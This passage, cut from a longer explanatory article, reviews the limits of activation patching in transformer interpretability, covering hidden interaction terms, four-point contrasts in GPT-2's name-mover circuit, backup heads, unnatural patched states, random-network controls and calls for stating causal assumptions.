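| A patched, B clamped: (2, 3) | −2 | 0 |
| B patched alone: (1, 6) | 0 | 0 |
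| Both patched: (2, 6) | 1 | 3 |

Running both designs is still not enough, because the product (a − 1)(b − 2a − 1)(b − 3) is zero on all three lines but equals 3 at (2, 6).

### Curved connections and larger circuits

The shape of the connection determines how complicated an interaction must be to go undetected. With a straight line, degree 2 is enough. Transformers also contain normalisation steps, which rescale activations to a standard size. Kadu and colleagues model one as b = β + ωa/√(κa² + ε). Removing the square root gives

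(b − β)²(κa² + ε) − ω²a² = 0,

a polynomial of degree 4 that can't be factored. Multiplying it by a − a₀ gives the simplest blind term, which has degree 5, so single-site patching across this connection can detect every polynomial interaction of degree 4 or less.

Softmax turns a transformer's attention scores into weights that add up to 1. With two scores, it gives an S-shaped curve built from exponentials, and no nonzero polynomial is zero along the whole curve. Single-site patching therefore has no polynomial blind spot of any degree. This holds only if we observe the entire curve, because for any finite set of states, some nonzero polynomial of high enough degree is zero at all of them.

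When the connections are linear, single-site patching leaves a larger share of the polynomial undetermined as the number of sites grows. For two sites, a cubic polynomial has 10 coefficients. Single-site patching determines 7 independent combinations of them, one from the unpatched state and three from each line, which leaves 3 undetermined, or 30%. For five sites, there are 56 coefficients, and single-site patching determines 16 combinations and leaves 40 undetermined, or 71.4%. Patching all the sites jointly at four values each would determine every coefficient, but it takes 16 runs for two sites and 1,024 for five.

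These percentages count dimensions in one class of hypotheses about idealised connections. They don't measure the share of real interactions that researchers overlook. Kadu and colleagues say that their exact results don't show whether a full transformer has any exactly blind mechanism.

### How visible the missing term is in trained models

Kadu and colleagues then examined 185 captures from GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B on five tasks. Each capture covers one pair of attention layers and one random seed, which determines the prompt and donors. It includes 448 single-site runs and 256 joint runs. The output was the logit difference, the model's score for the right answer minus its score for a wrong one.

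The recomputed states scattered around a line rather than lying exactly on it, so single-site patching could constrain every cubic term at least weakly. To assess how strongly it could constrain the term (a − a₀)(b − ma − c), the researchers estimated the term from the states alone and compared its mean square under single-site and joint patching. The mean square was more than ten times larger under joint patching in 171 of the 185 captures. Random cubic terms can also reach ratios near ten, so the researchers drew 200 of them for each capture. The estimated term had a higher ratio than 95% of these in 180 of the 185 captures.

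The ordinary product term passed the tenfold mark in 144 captures. It did nearly as well because B often changed very little when A changed, and the two terms are almost equal when m is close to zero.

The counts mean that an interaction of this form would be hard to notice with single-site patching, but they don't establish that the models contain one. They are also descriptive, because the researchers chose the analysis after inspecting the captures and because many captures share prompts.

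Using different ranges of values for single-site and joint patching can distort comparisons between them. In an earlier version, the single-site runs extrapolated beyond the donor values but the joint runs did not. Joint patching seemed to constrain at least one term less well than single-site patching in 105 captures. After the researchers matched the ranges, this happened in only 9 captures.

### The four-point contrast

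Suppose we have measured B's effect on the output with A unpatched. Does the same number apply after A changes? Let Y(a, b) be the output when we set the sites to a and b. The four-point contrast is B's effect with A patched minus its effect with A unpatched:

T = [Y(a, b) − Y(a, b₀)] − [Y(a₀, b) − Y(a₀, b₀)].

In the example, the hypothesis a + b gives (8 − 5) − (7 − 4) = 0. The rival gives (9 − 3) − (7 − 4) = 3, so B's effect doubles from 3 to 6 when A changes. Single-site patching gives only the second bracketed difference. The first requires one run with both sites patched and one with A patched and B clamped. A contrast of 3 doesn't identify the form of the interaction, because adding (a − 1)(b − 3) to a + b also gives 3.

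Kadu and colleagues measured the contrast in a well-studied circuit in GPT-2 small that completes sentences like the earlier one about Ann, Bob and the key. The circuit consists of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the text. Name Mover heads copy a name to the output, and S-Inhibition heads reduce the Name Movers' attention to the name that appears twice. An S-Inhibition head served as A and a Name Mover as B.

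In the median capture, the root mean square of the contrast over 256 joint states was 2.62% of the Name Mover's typical effect. The largest contrast in any single state of a capture was typically 17.4% of that effect. For these heads and prompts, the Name Mover's measured effect therefore carries over well on average. But the experimenters set the Name Mover's output themselves, so the result doesn't cover how S-Inhibition heads normally influence a Name Mover, which is by changing what it writes.

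Fitting a curve to the single-site data could not have produced this result. In the median capture, a cubic model fitted to those data missed the contrasts by 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 logits for a prediction of zero.

A preregistered replication used 24 new prompts from eight sentence templates. The contrast had to stay below 0.10 logits and below 1% of the Name Mover's full range of effects, and it did in all eight templates. Both limits were fairly generous. The first was more than ten times the original median of 0.00709 logits. The second was about 6.5% of the typical effect, because the full range was typically 6.47 times that effect.

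The replication also included control pairs, in which early heads with no known role in the task replaced the S-Inhibition heads. The contrast had to exceed ten times the computer's rounding noise to count as resolved. It did in all 281 usable captures of the circuit's own pairs but in only 111 of 268 control captures. The comparison between circuit and control pairs was therefore unresolved, and under the preregistered rule the whole result stays exploratory. The control heads also sit in earlier layers, so even a clear difference could have come from depth instead of function.

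### One head and the rest of the model

Two heads can combine almost additively while each interacts strongly with the rest of the model. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues show this in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) by patching in both directions. They pair each clean prompt with a corrupted one in which no name appears twice, then insert a head's clean output into the corrupted run and its corrupted output into the clean run.

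For Name Mover head 9.9, the first patch raised the logit difference by 2.575, but the second lowered it by only 0.294. The gap of −2.281 is a four-point contrast between the head and everything that bypasses it. This gap isn't comparable with the 2.62% above, because here the whole prompt changes around the head.

The size of this interaction is at most the product of three quantities: how far the head's output moves, how far the rest of the model's activity moves, and how sharply the output curves between the four runs. The mixed derivative limited the error of residual reuse in the same way. The interaction is therefore small when the prompts differ by one word. On a grammar task with such prompts, ranking GPT-2 small's heads by either patch gave almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.996. With the corrupted name prompts, the correlation was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in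 GPT-2 medium.

Neither ranking suits every purpose. Inserting clean outputs into the corrupted run assigns almost no importance to heads that detect repeated names, because that run has no repeated name for the heads they work with to process. Corrupting heads in the clean run underrates heads whose work other heads can take over.

### Backup and redundant causes

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) distinguishes two ways one cause can hide another. In overdetermination, two children throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same time, and either rock alone would have broken it. In preemption, the first rock breaks the bottle, but the second would have broken it if the first had missed.

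Suppose a network outputs 1 whenever component A₁ or A₂ is active. If both are active, switching off either one changes nothing, so a search that switches off one component at a time finds neither. If both are inactive, switching on either one changes the output. If the output instead requires both components, switching on just one when both are inactive does nothing, but switching off either one when both are active changes the output. Mueller therefore recommends testing in both directions.

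Backup heads are a case of preemption. In GPT-2 small, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that head 10.2 contributed 0.05 to the logit difference in the intact model and 0.31 after they patched the Name Movers with corrupted outputs. Head 11.2 went from lowering the logit difference by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24. But three other heads known as backups contributed about the same with or without the patch.

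Groups of heads can interact even more strongly. Corrupting the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while corrupting all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads add 1.44 to the logit difference when the circuit is intact, but they push the model towards the wrong name when it is corrupted.

Testing every combination of heads would find all such effects, but 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. It is unclear how much a one-at-a-time search misses. Mueller noted in 2024 that researchers had found backups in large language models but no clear case of simultaneous overdetermination, because the effects of components that push in the same direction usually add up, so each is measurable.

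Mueller also warns against assuming that causal effects are transitive. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder made the hiker duck, and ducking saved the hiker's life, but the hiker would have survived without the boulder. Likewise, if A affects B and B affects the output, A may still have no effect on the output.

### States that the network never produces

Joint and clamped runs can reveal hidden interactions because they leave the sloping line, which the model never does on our prompt without intervention. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* proves that such departures are hard to avoid. Suppose a layer's natural states fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre. With enough swaps, some combination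 will fall outside any shape except a box aligned with the coordinates. The paper also measured departures from the natural states under three common methods, including distributed alignment search.

A departure is harmless if it doesn't affect the later layers, but it can activate one of the hidden pathways mentioned earlier. The paper gives an example with four activations and a later unit that computes max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄). Class A has the natural states (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B has (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The unit outputs 0 for all four states.

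To turn B into A, a researcher might add the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first B state becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the unit now gives 0.5. In the paper's network, that is enough to change the answer to A, although no natural A state uses that unit. The experiment has switched on a different route to A from the one the network normally uses, so its result could be mistaken for evidence of how the network recognises class A.

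The same patch can also have delayed effects. When the paper adds a context signal and a third class, C, the patched state still gives A while the signal is below 0.75. Above 0.75 it gives C, though natural states never give C when the signal is below 1. Tests that use only weak signals would not detect this.

One partial remedy is to train the alignment to keep patched states close to natural states with the same high-level variable values. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, this reduced departures from natural states without lowering accuracy on swaps. This training makes hidden routes less likely but doesn't rule them out.

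Whether an unnatural state matters depends on the claim. An interaction that appears only in such states doesn't affect how the model answers this prompt without intervention, but it matters to someone who plans to edit both sites.

### Calls to state the assumptions

Two position papers from 2026 argue that researchers should state what their interventions can establish. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, list three assumptions behind a typical patching claim. The components under study must account for every causal route, the patch must not activate dormant routes, and the output measure must capture the behaviour of interest. Lin and Liu want researchers to state whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, number the assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would change if an assumption failed.

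Their first audit covered ten well-known papers. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Eight relied fully or partly on a validation score, such as how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, without separately stating the assumptions their causal claims required. In a second audit of 30 papers, two coders again found no such section, and 19 to 26 papers relied on a validation score in this way, depending on how strictly one counts.

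The second audit is weak evidence about what the papers contain, because the coders read only abstracts and basic details. A section on assumptions would normally appear in the main text. The coders also often disagreed about what counts as partial disclosure. Lin and Liu chose the first ten papers deliberately and don't claim that either audit measures how common the problem is.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in another paper titled *Position*, compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the evidence for them. About half could be read as claiming more than the methods supported. For instance, authors wrote that a component "encodes" a concept, or that they had found "the" circuit, based on patching results. Joshi and colleagues attribute this to unsettled terminology and don't conclude that the findings are unreliable.

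They add that patching can show that changing a component is enough to shift the output on average. This doesn't show that the component is necessary, or that no other component could do the same. For one prompt in a deterministic network, we can test necessity by removing the component and rerunning the prompt. As Joshi and colleagues stress, we must then say what else we hold fixed. In the first table, patching A gives the state (2, 5) or (2, 3), depending on whether B recomputes. Removing one component and rerunning the prompt can't establish uniqueness, which requires ruling out the alternatives.

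### Explanations found in random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis showed apparent brain activity related to the people's emotions, because it ran many tests without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar experiment with BERT, an older language model, with its weights replaced by random numbers. The researchers gave this randomized model 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on the activations predicted this better than chance.

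A standard statistical correction should remove the correlations. The classifier's success is harder to dismiss, because even a random network passes on information about its input. That success shows that the information is present, but not that training created a mechanism that uses it. The paper therefore recommends running the same analysis on randomised copies of the network. Twenty copies are enough for a test at the 5% level, since a trained network that beats all of them has a p-value of 1/21, or about 4.8%.

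This control would expose the flexible maps described earlier, which reached perfect accuracy on random networks. However, several explanations could still beat the random-network baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* attributes this problem in causal methods mainly to overdetermination, and recommends using a wider range of interventions. For methods that only predict from activations, it recommends restricting the explanations allowed.

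### When predicting interventions is enough

As Méloux and colleagues suggested, prediction and control may not require a unique explanation. An engineer may only want to know how certain edits will affect a model on certain kinds of prompts. If two explanations agree at every state the engineer will ever create, their differences elsewhere don't matter for this purpose, even if those differences lie in the blind space of every experiment so far.

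The engineer can test an explanation on edits and prompts drawn at random from the intended use. If the explanation correctly predicts all of 300 such cases, we can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about 1% of cases in that use. The test also covers hidden routes and backup heads, to the extent that they affect those cases. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* likewise concludes that large enough sets of test interventions can be sufficient for many practical projects.

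*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition in which teams submitted circuits for several language models. The organisers replaced everything outside each circuit with activations from a different prompt, then measured how closely the remaining circuit matched the full model on hidden test prompts. A score of 0 is perfect, and random circuits scored about 0.7. On the task with names, the best circuits scored between 0.01 and 0.03 in all four models, although the test used names that were absent from the public data. On difficult science questions, the best score was 0.18. A circuit can score well even if other circuits also work.

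The disclosure demands also have limits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work, which generates hypotheses instead of testing them, and studies of what users understand. Lin and Liu apply their rules only to papers that make causal claims.

Joshi and colleagues discuss a broader pragmatic view that researchers should judge interpretability by success on well-chosen tasks. They reply that success on a test task supports a claim about other tasks only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test and fail elsewhere. They cite classifiers, built on a model's internal features, that worked on familiar data but failed when the data changed. An engineer whose edits or prompts change faces the same risk, because the new cases may put the model in states where explanations that previously agreed make different predictions.
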